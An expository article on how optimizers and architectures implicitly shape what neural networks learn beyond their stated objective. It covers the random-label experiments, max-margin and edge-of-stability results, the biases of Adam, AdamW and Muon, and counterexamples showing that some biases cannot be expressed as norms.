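# Implicit biases of architectures and optimizers as unstated parts of a neural network's objective

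## What a training objective leaves undecided

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, and training sets those values so that the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. The training objective defines "good" by specifying a quantity to minimise or maximise, such as an average error or an expected reward. The objective seldom determines which network training produces, because many settings of the values satisfy it equally well. The search procedure and the structure of the network favour some of these settings over others. Researchers call the search procedure's part of this preference its implicit bias, and some treat it as an unstated part of the objective that affects the result as a written term would.

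If the stated objective leaves the outcome open, knowing what a network was trained to do is not enough to predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs. People often predict this from the training task, reasoning that a network trained to label photographs will label photographs. The biases of the optimizer and the architecture are the obvious candidates for what else determines the behavior.

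### Weights, loss and gradient descent

The adjustable values are the network's weights. In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) describe a simple network as a layered graph of nodes, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the result on. The architecture specifies how many neurons there are, how they connect and which function they apply. It defines a family of functions, one for each setting of the weights, and training selects one of them.

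A loss measures how far the network's output is from the correct answer. A common choice is the squared difference between them. The objective is usually the average loss over the training examples.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

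w(next) = w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from one example or a small batch at a time.

Training usually starts from randomly drawn weights and goes through the examples in random order. The computer generates these random choices from a number called the random seed, so two runs with the same code and data but different seeds begin at different weights. Stein and Raidl argue that a small difference at the start of training can grow into a large difference in the result.

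A network with two weights and one training example shows how an objective can leave the outputs on new inputs undecided. Suppose the network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the example has input (2, 1) and correct answer 10. The loss is zero whenever 2w₁ + w₂ = 10, so the weights (4, 2), (5, 0) and (0, 10) all fit the example perfectly, as does every other point on that line. But on a new input, (0, 1), those three networks output 2, 0 and 10. In a linear model like this one, each example imposes one equation on the weights, so when there are more weights than examples, the weights can move in some directions without changing the fit. Larger networks are not linear, but spare weights give them the same kind of freedom.

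### The random-label experiment

A network generalizes when it does well on new examples from the same source as the training data. One conventional explanation credited the family of functions the network could represent, which was supposed to be too limited to fit anything but a real pattern. The other credited an explicit regularizer, a penalty that designers add to the objective to discourage complicated solutions. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) cast doubt on both explanations by changing the data in one way.

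Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image networks on the true labels, then trained them again on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "airplane", to use an example from the 2021 republished version of their paper, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*. The random labels have no connection to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising the label for each picture. The following results are for CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with the explicit regularizers switched off.

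| Network | Number of weights | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | true | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
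| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the networks that had memorised noise did no better than chance on new pictures. Memorising took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels, and Zhang and colleagues did not have to change the optimizer's settings. On ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. The CIFAR10 networks also fitted images made of random pixels. When only a share of the labels was corrupted, the networks still fitted every label, and the error on new pictures rose steadily with the share.

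The paper also proves that, for any n examples with d input values each, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling. CIFAR10, as prepared for the experiments, has 50,000 pictures of 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so the formula gives 102,352 weights. The small Inception network has about sixteen times as many. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist in one construction. The experiments showed that gradient descent reaches such weights in ordinary networks.

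The two runs differ in their data, and better data could by itself account for better test results. The experiment matters because it shows that the network can fit random labels. If someone keeps the true labels on 40,000 of the CIFAR10 pictures and gives the other 10,000 random ones, the network can fit all 50,000, and the resulting weights are perfect on the 40,000 and useless on the rest. Ordinary training on the 40,000 alone ends at weights that are just as perfect there and do far better on the remaining pictures. The training error on the 40,000 and the network's capacity are the same in both cases, so something else must explain why training ends at the useful weights.

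Explicit regularizers explain at most part of this generalization. When Zhang and colleagues switched off weight decay (shrinking all weights slightly at every step) and random cropping of the pictures, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from 89.05% to 85.75%. On ImageNet, removing all explicit regularizers lowered accuracy by 18 points, from 77.84% to 59.80%. That is a large drop, but most of the generalization survived, since guessing would have given 0.1%. Regularizers also did not reliably prevent memorising. With weight decay and dropout, another standard regularizer, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of its random labels, although AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR10.

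The puzzle predates 2016. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces it to work from the 1990s, says the random-label experiment sharpened it, and concludes that no satisfactory explanation had appeared since. Stein and Raidl still list implicit regularization, another name for implicit bias, among the surprising training phenomena that researchers are trying to explain.

### Inductive bias and its sources

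Inductive bias is anything besides the training data that makes a learner prefer one solution to another that fits the data equally well. A person who continues the series 2, 4, 6 with 8 has an inductive bias, since infinitely many formulas produce the same first three numbers and a different fourth. In a neural network, this preference can have several sources, and the two-weight network is small enough to show most of them separately.

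An explicit regularizer is the easiest to recognise, because it is written into the objective. Suppose the designers add a small multiple of w₁² + w₂² to the loss. This sum is 20 at (4, 2), 25 at (5, 0) and 100 at (0, 10), and (4, 2) has the lowest value on the line of perfect fits. The minimum of the new objective is therefore very near that point. Weight decay has the same effect under plain gradient descent.

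Suppose we remove the penalty and start gradient descent at (0, 0). For this example, the gradient is always a multiple of the input, (2, 1), so every step moves the weights along that direction, and with small steps the search ends at (4, 2). These are the smallest weights that fit the example perfectly, even though the objective no longer favors small weights. This is implicit bias, the part of the inductive bias that comes from how the optimizer searches rather than from the objective. The result also depends on the starting point. From (0, 5), the same procedure ends at (2, 6), which outputs 6 instead of 2 for the new input (0, 1).

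Zhang and colleagues give the general argument for linear models. SGD that starts from zero can reach only solutions that are weighted sums of the training inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such solution fits all the labels, and it has the smallest weights of any perfect fit, measured by the sum of their squares. They also show that this bias towards small weights explains little about generalization by itself. On a set of handwritten digits, a preprocessing step halved the test error of the smallest-weight solution, from 1.2% to 0.6%, even though the size of its weights (the square root of that sum of squares) rose from about 220 to 390.

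An architectural prior is the preference among functions that comes from a network's structure and initial weights, before any training. In the table above, Inception applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so it treats a local pattern in much the same way wherever it appears, while the fully connected network does not share filters across positions. The two have similar numbers of weights, and both fitted the true labels perfectly, but on new pictures Inception was right 85.75% of the time and the fully connected network 52.39%. The experimenters also started Inception at a learning rate ten times as high, which confounds the comparison, but a gap of 33 points is hard to attribute to the learning rate alone.

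### Three ways to predict a machine

Predicting a network from its training is a case of a wider strategy that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He considers someone who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its moves. The player can take any of three stances towards the machine.

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing the effects of the input through the circuits. This would work in principle but is hopeless in practice. However, only the physical stance lets anyone predict a malfunction, such as the machine doing nothing because it is unplugged.

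From the design stance, the player ignores the circuits and relies on knowing what the parts are for. A player who knows the program can work out the computer's response to any move by following the program's instructions. The prediction holds as long as the machine works as designed. Dennett (1981) illustrates this in *True Believers* with an alarm clock. Almost anyone can predict when it will ring without knowing whether it contains gears or a chip. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the prediction has to come from physics instead of the design.

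The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way, so a player had to rely on the intentional stance. The player treats the machine as a rational agent with goals and information, works out its best move, and expects that move. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so it fails wherever the design has a weakness. Dennett considers the choice among the stances pragmatic. The same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when improving the program, and the physical stance when repairing the hardware.

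### The training process as designer

The design stance requires a design, and it is not obvious where to look for one in the case of a trained network. Programmers wrote the chess computer's instructions, but for a network they write what *Learning by Design* (2021) calls the machine learner, a program that produces a model from data, so they influence the model only indirectly. No programmer wrote the rule an image classifier uses to tell a panda from a bear. Anyone can follow the classifier's computation step by step, but it consists of millions of multiplications that no one has given a purpose, so following it is more like taking the physical stance than the design stance.

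One proposal keeps the design stance but treats the training process as the designer, in the sense in which natural selection designed the heart. An observer can then predict a classifier's behavior from the fact that training made it to sort pictures, without knowing how its weights sort them. This fits Dennett's own usage, since he counts hearts, kidneys and plants among the systems that the design stance can predict, although no one planned them. He also argues in the 1971 paper that evidence of natural selection on a distant planet would entitle a visitor to assume that its creatures were well designed for their surroundings.

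Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues more fully that training can confer functions. He starts from a mainstream theory in the philosophy of biology, in which a trait's function is whatever effect caused selection to preserve it. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. He argues that training is similar because it preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that do not. In AlexNet, some pattern of internal activity may correlate with pictures of pandas. The weights that turn this pattern into the output "panda" survive because that output was correct, so they acquire the function of producing it.

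Some things persist because of their effects without having a function, which is a known difficulty for theories of this family. For example, a leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but releasing gas is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who identifies natural selection and learning from feedback as two processes that create functions, rather than looking for one formula that excludes such cases. Butlin also grants that the analogy between natural selection and training is imperfect, since selection changes the traits of a population while training changes a single system. The main point still holds, because the design stance requires a history that explains the parts by what they achieve, and training provides one.

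The argument supports attributing functions to a network, which is a weaker claim than attributing goals to it, since a heart also has a function but no goals. Butlin says that AlexNet likewise has functions but not goals, and reserves goals for systems whose training takes account of how their outputs affect what happens next, as reinforcement learning (training by reward) does. The essay *Making the “stance” explicit* is more cautious about reinforcement learning, arguing that training a system to collect high reward does not imply that reward is its goal, or that it has a goal at all. The essay applies the design stance to GPT, a language model, by describing it as made to predict the next piece of a text. It objects to calling GPT "just" a text predictor, because "just" rules out every other way of explaining it. Even the design description becomes less simple once developers train the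 model further as a chat assistant.

A less visible complication arises even when a network has a single objective and a single round of training. If the training process is the designer, the design should follow from what that process does, which is more than its objective states. In the two-weight network, we can predict from the stated objective that the output for (2, 1) will be 10, but we can't predict the output for (0, 1). Someone who also knows that gradient descent started from zero can predict that the output for (0, 1) will be 2. Both predictions draw on the history that made the network, but no one wrote the basis for the second into the objective. The second counts as a prediction from what the network "was trained to do" only if that phrase covers the biases of the search and the architecture as well as the stated objective.

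## Biases that can be written as an added term

The two-weight network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its new training example has the input (1, 2) and the correct answer 5, so every point on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 has zero loss. Three optimizers start at (0, 0) and take smaller steps as they approach the line.

Gradient descent again moves along the input and meets the line at (1, 2). Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it moves both weights by the same amount and reaches (5/3, 5/3). Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient component. Here that is always the second weight, because its input is twice as large, so coordinate descent ends at (0, 2.5). The three networks give the same output on the training example but different outputs on the new input (3, 1).

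| Optimizer | Final weights | Output for (3, 1) | L2 norm | L∞ norm | L1 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 5 | 2.24 | 2 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 6.67 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of squares, the L∞ norm is the largest absolute value, and the L1 norm is the sum of absolute values. Each optimizer has found the perfect fit that minimizes one of these norms. A perfect fit outputs 5 for the input (1, 2). The output is at most 3 times the L∞ norm of the weights, so that norm must be at least 5/3, which is the value sign descent reaches. The output is at most 2 times the L1 norm, so that norm must be at least 2.5, the value coordinate descent reaches. The output is also at most √5 times the L2 norm, so the smallest possible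 L2 norm is √5, or about 2.24.

Adding a vanishingly small multiple of the matching norm to the loss would give the same three results, just as the penalty on w₁² + w₂² did earlier for gradient descent. The norm therefore acts as a hidden term in the objective that determines which solution training finds.

Zhang and colleagues showed that the argument for gradient descent also holds for several training examples. The arguments for the other two methods rely on the gradient keeping the same direction throughout training, which it may not do with several examples. All three arguments assume a linear model, squared error and weights that start at zero.

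### The maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never reaches zero. Suppose a linear classifier gives the input x the score w·x, and each label y is +1 or −1. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−u)), where u = y(w·x) is positive when the classifier is right. If some weights classify every example correctly, the data are linearly separable, and doubling those weights lowers the loss further. The weights therefore grow without limit during training, and there is no smallest perfect fit. But doubling the weights doesn't change the sign of any score, so the classification depends only on their direction.

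Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that this direction converges to the maximum-margin separator, which makes the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example (the margin) as large as possible.

This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−u), so an example with u = 10 contributes about 22,000 times as much as one with u = 20. As the weights grow, almost all of the gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary. The weights end up pointing along a positive combination of those examples alone, which is the condition that identifies the maximum-margin separator.

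The theorem requires separable data, a loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. It holds from any starting point, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also emphasises, because the effect of the starting point becomes negligible as the weights grow. With squared error, that effect would persist.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that the maximum margin plays the same role in classification as the minimum norm in regression. Maximizing the margin at a fixed L2 norm gives the same direction as minimizing the L2 norm while keeping u at least 1 for every example. Soudry and colleagues cite a 2004 result by Rosset and colleagues that expresses this bias as an added term. Adding λ‖w‖² to the logistic loss and letting λ shrink to zero makes the best direction approach that of the maximum-margin separator. At any fixed positive λ, the two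 directions generally differ. Coordinate descent with small steps corresponds in the same way to a vanishing L1 penalty.

The penalty applies to the weights, so it depends on how the designers parametrise the classifier. If they add a constant offset b to the score by appending a 1 to every input, gradient descent minimises ‖w‖² + b², whereas the standard maximum-margin classifier penalises only ‖w‖². The two methods can represent the same classifiers but can select different ones.

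Convergence is also very slow, so an ordinary training run stops long before the limit. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t after t steps, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for instance from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

Soudry and colleagues looked for signs of the effect in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR10 without explicit regularizers. Like Inception, this network shares its filters across positions.

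| Epoch (pass through the data) | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss | L2 norm of last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 400 | 0.07% | 9.1% | 0.77 | 20.3 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 | 25.9 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 | 27.54 |

The theory explains why the validation loss rose while the validation error fell. Larger weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes, so the total loss can rise even when there are fewer of them. However, the run is weak evidence that a growing margin improves generalization, because the validation error had already fallen to 9.1% by epoch 400 and the next 3,600 epochs lowered it by only another 0.2 percentage points.

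The theorem also does not cover this network, because the network is not linear. Soudry and colleagues could extend the proof to a deep network only when a single layer trains and, from some point on, no neuron switches on or off for any training example. In 2020, Lyu and Li extended the result to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. A network with two layers of ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs) and no offsets is homogeneous, since doubling every weight quadruples its output. *Position* (2026) reports that in Lyu and Li's experiments on two sets of small pictures, a smoothed version of the margin kept growing after the networks had fitted the training data.

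The extension gives a weaker prediction than the linear theorem. The problem is no longer convex, so a direction can satisfy the first-order conditions for a maximum margin without having the largest margin. The norm also measures all the weights together, and Soudry and colleagues point out that nobody knows in general how to translate it into a preference among functions. Many modern networks are also not homogeneous, because they contain offsets or skip connections. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers with many classes, does have the required tail, and image classifiers often fit their training data perfectly. But the theorem does not cover a network whose training stops before it fits every example.

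### A penalty on the gradient

Norms and margins describe where training ends. A different line of work describes the path, by comparing gradient descent with gradient flow, the smooth curve that the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. Real steps have a finite length, and on a curved loss they leave that smooth curve. In 2021, Barrett and Dherin argued that gradient descent stays closer to the gradient flow of a modified loss:

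L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

The added term penalises steep places, more strongly at higher learning rates. Regis and Chewi (2026) explain the general method, taken from numerical analysis, in *Rod Flow*. Suppose a point moves along a smooth curve with velocity V(x). After a time η it has moved by ηV, plus a correction of (η²/2)∇V·V because its velocity changes along the way. A discrete step moves by ηV alone. To make the curve pass through the discrete points, we must subtract (η/2)∇V·V from the velocity.

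For gradient descent, V is −∇L, and the corrected velocity is −∇L − (η/2)H∇L, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, the corrected velocity is the negative gradient of the modified loss.

For the loss L = aw²/2, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηa, which is 0.9 when ηa = 0.1. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies w by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048, and the modified flow multiplies it by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003, so the added term removes about 93% of the error. But when ηa = 1.9, gradient descent multiplies w by −0.9, and w jumps across the minimum at every step. The modified flow multiplies w by 0.02 and cannot reproduce these jumps, because no smooth flow on a line can make w keep changing sign.

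Unlike a norm, this term cannot rank the perfect fits, because it is zero wherever the gradient is zero, including at every minimum. It can affect which fit training reaches only by changing the path. In the opening example, the path stays the same because the corrected velocity still points along the input, and the flow still ends at (1, 2).

Smith and colleagues derived a version for stochastic gradients in the same year. They averaged over the possible random batch orders in an epoch and found that the penalty becomes η/4 times the average of ‖∇L_k‖², where L_k is the loss on batch k. This average equals ‖∇L‖² plus the variance of the batch gradients, so stochastic training also penalizes weights at which the batch gradients differ. The derivation assumes that the weights move little during an epoch, so it applies only when the learning rate is small enough.

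Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, tested the full-batch version on neural networks. It tracked gradient descent slightly better than plain gradient flow did while the curvature was low enough for stable training, but gradient flow was already a good approximation in that regime. Most of the gap between gradient flow and gradient descent appeared later, when the weights began to oscillate, and the modified flow failed there.

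Random noise in training can also produce an added term. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, start from the fact that different weights can give the same function. If a model multiplies its input by θ = uv, then doubling u and halving v leaves the function unchanged. They approximate SGD by gradient flow with random noise and calculate which values of θ the process favours in the long run. For positive θ, the process behaves as if c log θ were added to the loss L(θ), where c grows with the strength of the noise. This term favours small values of θ. The general formula replaces log θ with the logarithm of a determinant computed from the model's symmetry.

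The theory predicts that training equalises the sizes of paired weights such as u and v. Aladrah and colleagues observed this in a small ReLU network, in a single attention layer and in a model that fills in the missing entries of a matrix. These tests are small, and the derivation assumes that noise is equally strong in every direction and at every point. The noise in real SGD comes from differences between batches and has neither property. With squared error, this noise disappears once the network fits every example exactly.

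### The edge of stability

The sharpness of the loss is its largest curvature at the current weights, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian. On a quadratic loss with sharpness S, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum along the most curved direction by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it on the other side. Traditional analyses therefore assumed that the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout training.

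Gradient descent on a neural network often doesn't diverge when the sharpness exceeds the stability threshold. Cohen and colleagues trained a Vision Transformer on part of CIFAR10 with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The sharpness rose early in training, as it usually does for reasons nobody has yet explained, and crossed 200 at about step 2,900. The weights began to oscillate and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below the threshold without any intervention, and the oscillations died down. For the rest of training, the sharpness hovered around 200 while the loss fell over the long run. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

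Earlier work by Damian and colleagues explains why the weights do not fly apart. Suppose they oscillate around a central point w̄, and are currently displaced from it by a distance x along the most curved direction u. The gradient at the displaced point is approximately

∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²∇S(w̄)

The middle term changes sign with x, so it drives the oscillation and averages out. The last term contains x², which is positive whether x is positive or negative. Every step therefore includes a small move towards lower sharpness, and the move is larger when the oscillation is wider.

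Cohen and colleagues average over the oscillations to obtain what they call the central flow:

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

Here σ² is the average of x², and its value follows from the requirement that the sharpness never rise above 2/η. Below this threshold, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. At the threshold, σ² takes the value that exactly cancels the sharpness's tendency to rise. When several directions reach the threshold together, a matrix replaces σ² and keeps the curvature in all of them from exceeding 2/η.

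Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, gives an example with two weights and the loss ½(y + x)x² − ε(x + y), where ε is a small number. The loss has a valley along x = 0, and its curvature across the valley equals y. The gradient with respect to y is ½x² − ε. While x stays near zero, y rises steadily and the valley sharpens. With a learning rate of 0.3, y reaches the threshold at 6.67, and x starts to oscillate. Once x² averages 2ε, the two terms of the gradient cancel on average and y stops rising. The stated loss would keep falling if y kept growing along the valley, so the objective alone doesn't explain why y stops there.

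The sharpness penalty's strength changes during training, unlike an ordinary regularizer's. The penalty is in effect a constraint, so the central flow minimises the loss within the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η. Doubling the learning rate η from 0.01 to 0.02 lowers this limit from 200 to 100. Unlike the gradient penalty, the constraint can rule out perfect fits that are too sharp. It does not rank the remaining fits, and which one training reaches still depends on the starting point and the path.

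Cohen and colleagues found that the central flow tracked gradient descent much more closely than gradient flow did on six architectures, including convolutional networks, a Transformer and Mamba, a newer type of sequence model. The central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long stretches of training, and its outputs generally matched those of the trained network. This is a stronger result than showing that a trained network is flatter than expected, because the central flow predicts the particular network that training produces.

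However, the prediction requires the starting weights, and computing the flow takes much more work than training the network. Cohen and colleagues could therefore test only small networks, on part of CIFAR10 and on a sequence-sorting task. They used the whole training set at every step, whereas practical training uses small batches. SGD pushes towards low curvature even more strongly, but nobody knows whether a comparable flow exists for it. The approximation was also less accurate at high learning rates, with cross-entropy loss and in ReLU networks. Because the theory treats the loss as a black box, it does not explain how limiting sharpness affects the function the network computes.

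Cohen and colleagues derived the central flow by informal averaging and used experiments to confirm it. Three papers from 2026 give it a stronger mathematical basis. Berthier obtains the flow as a limit of gradient descent when the valley becomes very sharp compared with the slope along its floor. His analysis treats the jumps across the valley as fastest, the rise and fall of the sharpness as slower, and the drift along the floor as slowest. He calls the method formal rather than rigorous and its results conjectures with strong supporting evidence. The method assumes that the limiting path stays below the threshold, and he notes that this assumption can fail in artificial examples.

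In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi derive a similar model from exact equations for pairs of consecutive steps. The model follows the midpoint between two steps and the distance between them, both of which change smoothly even while the weights jump back and forth. In a later paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), they derive both flows from a single function of two successive weight settings. They find that the rod flow averages only over the jumps, while the central flow also averages over the slower cycles in the sharpness. They also correct an error in *Rod Flow* and derive new central flows for optimizers with momentum, which carry part of each step into the next.

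### Adam, AdamW and Muon

Developers seldom train large networks with plain gradient descent. Many use Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares. Adam divides the first average by the square root of the second and moves the weight by the result times the learning rate. If a weight's gradient stays about the same for a while, this ratio is close to +1 or −1, and Adam resembles sign descent, which found the solution with the smallest L∞ norm in the opening example.

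Adam's bias differs from gradient descent's. Soudry and colleagues trained linear classifiers on a small separable data set with both methods. Gradient descent approached the L2 maximum-margin separator, with or without momentum. Adam also classified every example correctly, but it had not reached that separator after two million epochs. They cite follow-up work by Gunasekar and colleagues on AdaGrad, an older relative of Adam, in which the final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. If so, writing AdaGrad's bias as a norm requires knowing how the run was set up.

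Adam-type optimizers also have a curvature penalty. Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. RMSProp gives each weight its own step size, and they showed that its oscillations adjust these step sizes to the local curvature, although it never computes the curvature. In the limit of a high learning rate and short averaging, the loss gains a term equal to η²/4 times the sum of the inverse step sizes, which is the smallest sum that keeps training stable. This sum is large in sharply curved regions, so the term steers the weights away from them. When Cohen and colleagues removed the penalty, the flow moved into sharper regions, had to take smaller steps and lowered the loss more slowly. Regis and Chewi extended the central flow to Adam and AdamW, and showed that it tracks AdamW on a small fully connected network.

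AdamW is Adam with weight decay as a separate part of each step. If we replace Adam's ratio with the sign of the gradient g, the step becomes

w(next) = w − η(sign(g) + λw)

where λ is the strength of the decay. The sign term can push a weight by at most η, and the decay pulls it back by ηλ|w|. Beyond 1/λ the pull is stronger than any push, so all the weights end up between −1/λ and 1/λ. A weight can come to rest at the boundary only if the loss is still pushing it outwards, and anywhere inside only if its gradient is zero. These are the first-order conditions for minimising the loss subject to a limit of 1/λ on the L∞ norm.

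In the opening example, λ = 0.8 limits each weight to 1.25. The output for (1, 2) can be at most 3.75, so the network cannot reach the correct answer of 5, and training ends at (1.25, 1.25). An L2 penalty would not give equal weights, because the second input is twice as large.

Muon, a newer optimizer, treats each layer's weights as a matrix rather than a list. A matrix stretches its inputs by different factors along different directions, and these factors are its singular values. Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix and replaces all its nonzero singular values with 1 before taking the step. For example, an averaged gradient with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Muon turns it into the identity matrix, which acts equally along both directions, whereas sign descent would turn it into a matrix of four ones, which acts along only one.

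Muon's step is the steepest descent step under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value. With learning rate η and AdamW's form of weight decay with coefficient λ, each step multiplies the existing weights by 1 − ηλ and then adds at most η to their spectral norm. The norm therefore settles at or below 1/λ. If the weights stop changing, they satisfy the first-order conditions for minimising the loss under that limit, just as with AdamW and the L∞ norm.

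Real training only partly meets the assumptions of these two results. Adam's ratio is close to ±1 when the gradients are steady, but gradients that change sign from batch to batch cancel in the first average and not in the second, which makes the steps much smaller. Muon replaces the singular values only approximately, to save computation. Both derivations describe points where the weights have stopped changing, whereas developers usually stop training after a fixed number of steps. The limit may also have no effect. With λ = 0.1, a common setting, AdamW limits each weight to a magnitude of 10, which does not constrain a network whose weights are all far smaller. Developers who use Muon also tend to keep AdamW for the parameters that are not hidden-layer matrices, so the norm can differ between parts of a network.

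## Biases that cannot be written as an added term

A hidden term can explain any training outcome if it is chosen after training. For example, a penalty could be 0 on the network that training produced and 1 on every other network. That network minimises the penalty, so the penalty "explains" why training ended there. *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss* (Vardi and Shamir, 2020) mentions this penalty in order to exclude it. It can't be used to predict the outcome, because nobody can define it without first training the network. A constant penalty is also uninformative, since every perfect fit minimises it.

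A hidden term is therefore meaningful only if someone fixes the rule for calculating it before seeing the data. For every training set that the network ends up fitting perfectly, the final weights must then have the lowest value of the same function R among all weights that fit that set perfectly.

This stricter claim can fail. Suppose weights A and B each fit both of two training sets perfectly, but training ends at A on one set and at B on the other. R must then have the same value at A and B. If enough such pairs exist, R must be the same everywhere, so adding it has no effect. This argument applies only to functions of the weights alone, so it doesn't rule out a penalty such as sharpness, whose formula is fixed but whose value also depends on the data.

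### A matrix with one missing entry

Matrix completion, the task of filling in a matrix's missing entries from the known ones, is a standard test case for implicit bias. The model writes the matrix as a product of two or more matrices, and training adjusts these factors until their product matches the known entries. The model is equivalent to a linear network with one layer per factor. Gunasekar and colleagues found that gradient descent from small weights tends to produce low-rank matrices, which have few nonzero singular values. They conjectured that the hidden term was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Arora and colleagues conjectured instead that no norm could be the hidden term.

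Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, proved the second conjecture with a 2×2 matrix. Its rows are (x, 1) and (1, 0), and only x is missing. Every value of x fits the known entries perfectly. Every norm grows without limit as x does, so minimising a norm would keep x within a fixed range, and minimising the nuclear norm would make it 0.

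A preference for low rank instead favors values of x far from 0. At x = 0 both singular values are 1, while at x = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so the matrix is close to rank 1. No value of x makes the rank exactly 1, so Razin and Cohen use the effective rank, a continuous measure based on the relative sizes of the singular values. It falls from 2 at x = 0 to about 1.06 at x = 10.

They proved that the determinant of the product never changes sign under gradient flow. Every perfect fit has determinant x·0 − 1·1 = −1. If the determinant starts positive, training can approach a perfect fit only by making x ever larger. For example, when the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two known entries are close to 1, x must be above about 100 to keep the determinant positive. As the loss approaches zero, x and every norm of the product go to infinity, and the effective rank approaches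 1. Under common random initializations, the determinant starts positive half the time.

The proof assumes infinitely small steps and a balanced start, in which the initial weights of neighbouring layers match in a particular way. It also assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for two layers whose product starts at a small multiple of the identity matrix. In their experiments with ordinary gradient descent, the missing entry grew as the loss fell, including in deeper models. The result does not require the known entry to be exactly 0. If it is 0.01, a run that starts with a positive determinant and reaches zero loss must end with x at 100 or more, which is finite but far from the value that gives the smallest norm.

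### A single ReLU neuron

Vardi and Shamir went beyond norms and ruled out every informative function of the weights, for a network that consists of one ReLU neuron. Their training set has three examples. The inputs are (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), and the correct answers are 16, 18 and 0. Whatever the value of γ, the weights (5, −1, s) fit perfectly for every s ≤ 0, and s = 0 gives the smallest L2 norm. Gradient flow from zero ends at different values of s:

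| γ | Final value of s |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

The third example causes the difference. Early in training the second weight rises, so the neuron gives the third input a positive output, and the correction pushes the second and third weights down. Later the second weight falls towards −1 and the output for the third input drops to zero. The ReLU is flat there, so this example stops contributing to the gradient. The other two inputs have a zero in the third position, so the third weight stays where it was. A larger γ pushes that weight further down before the output reaches zero.

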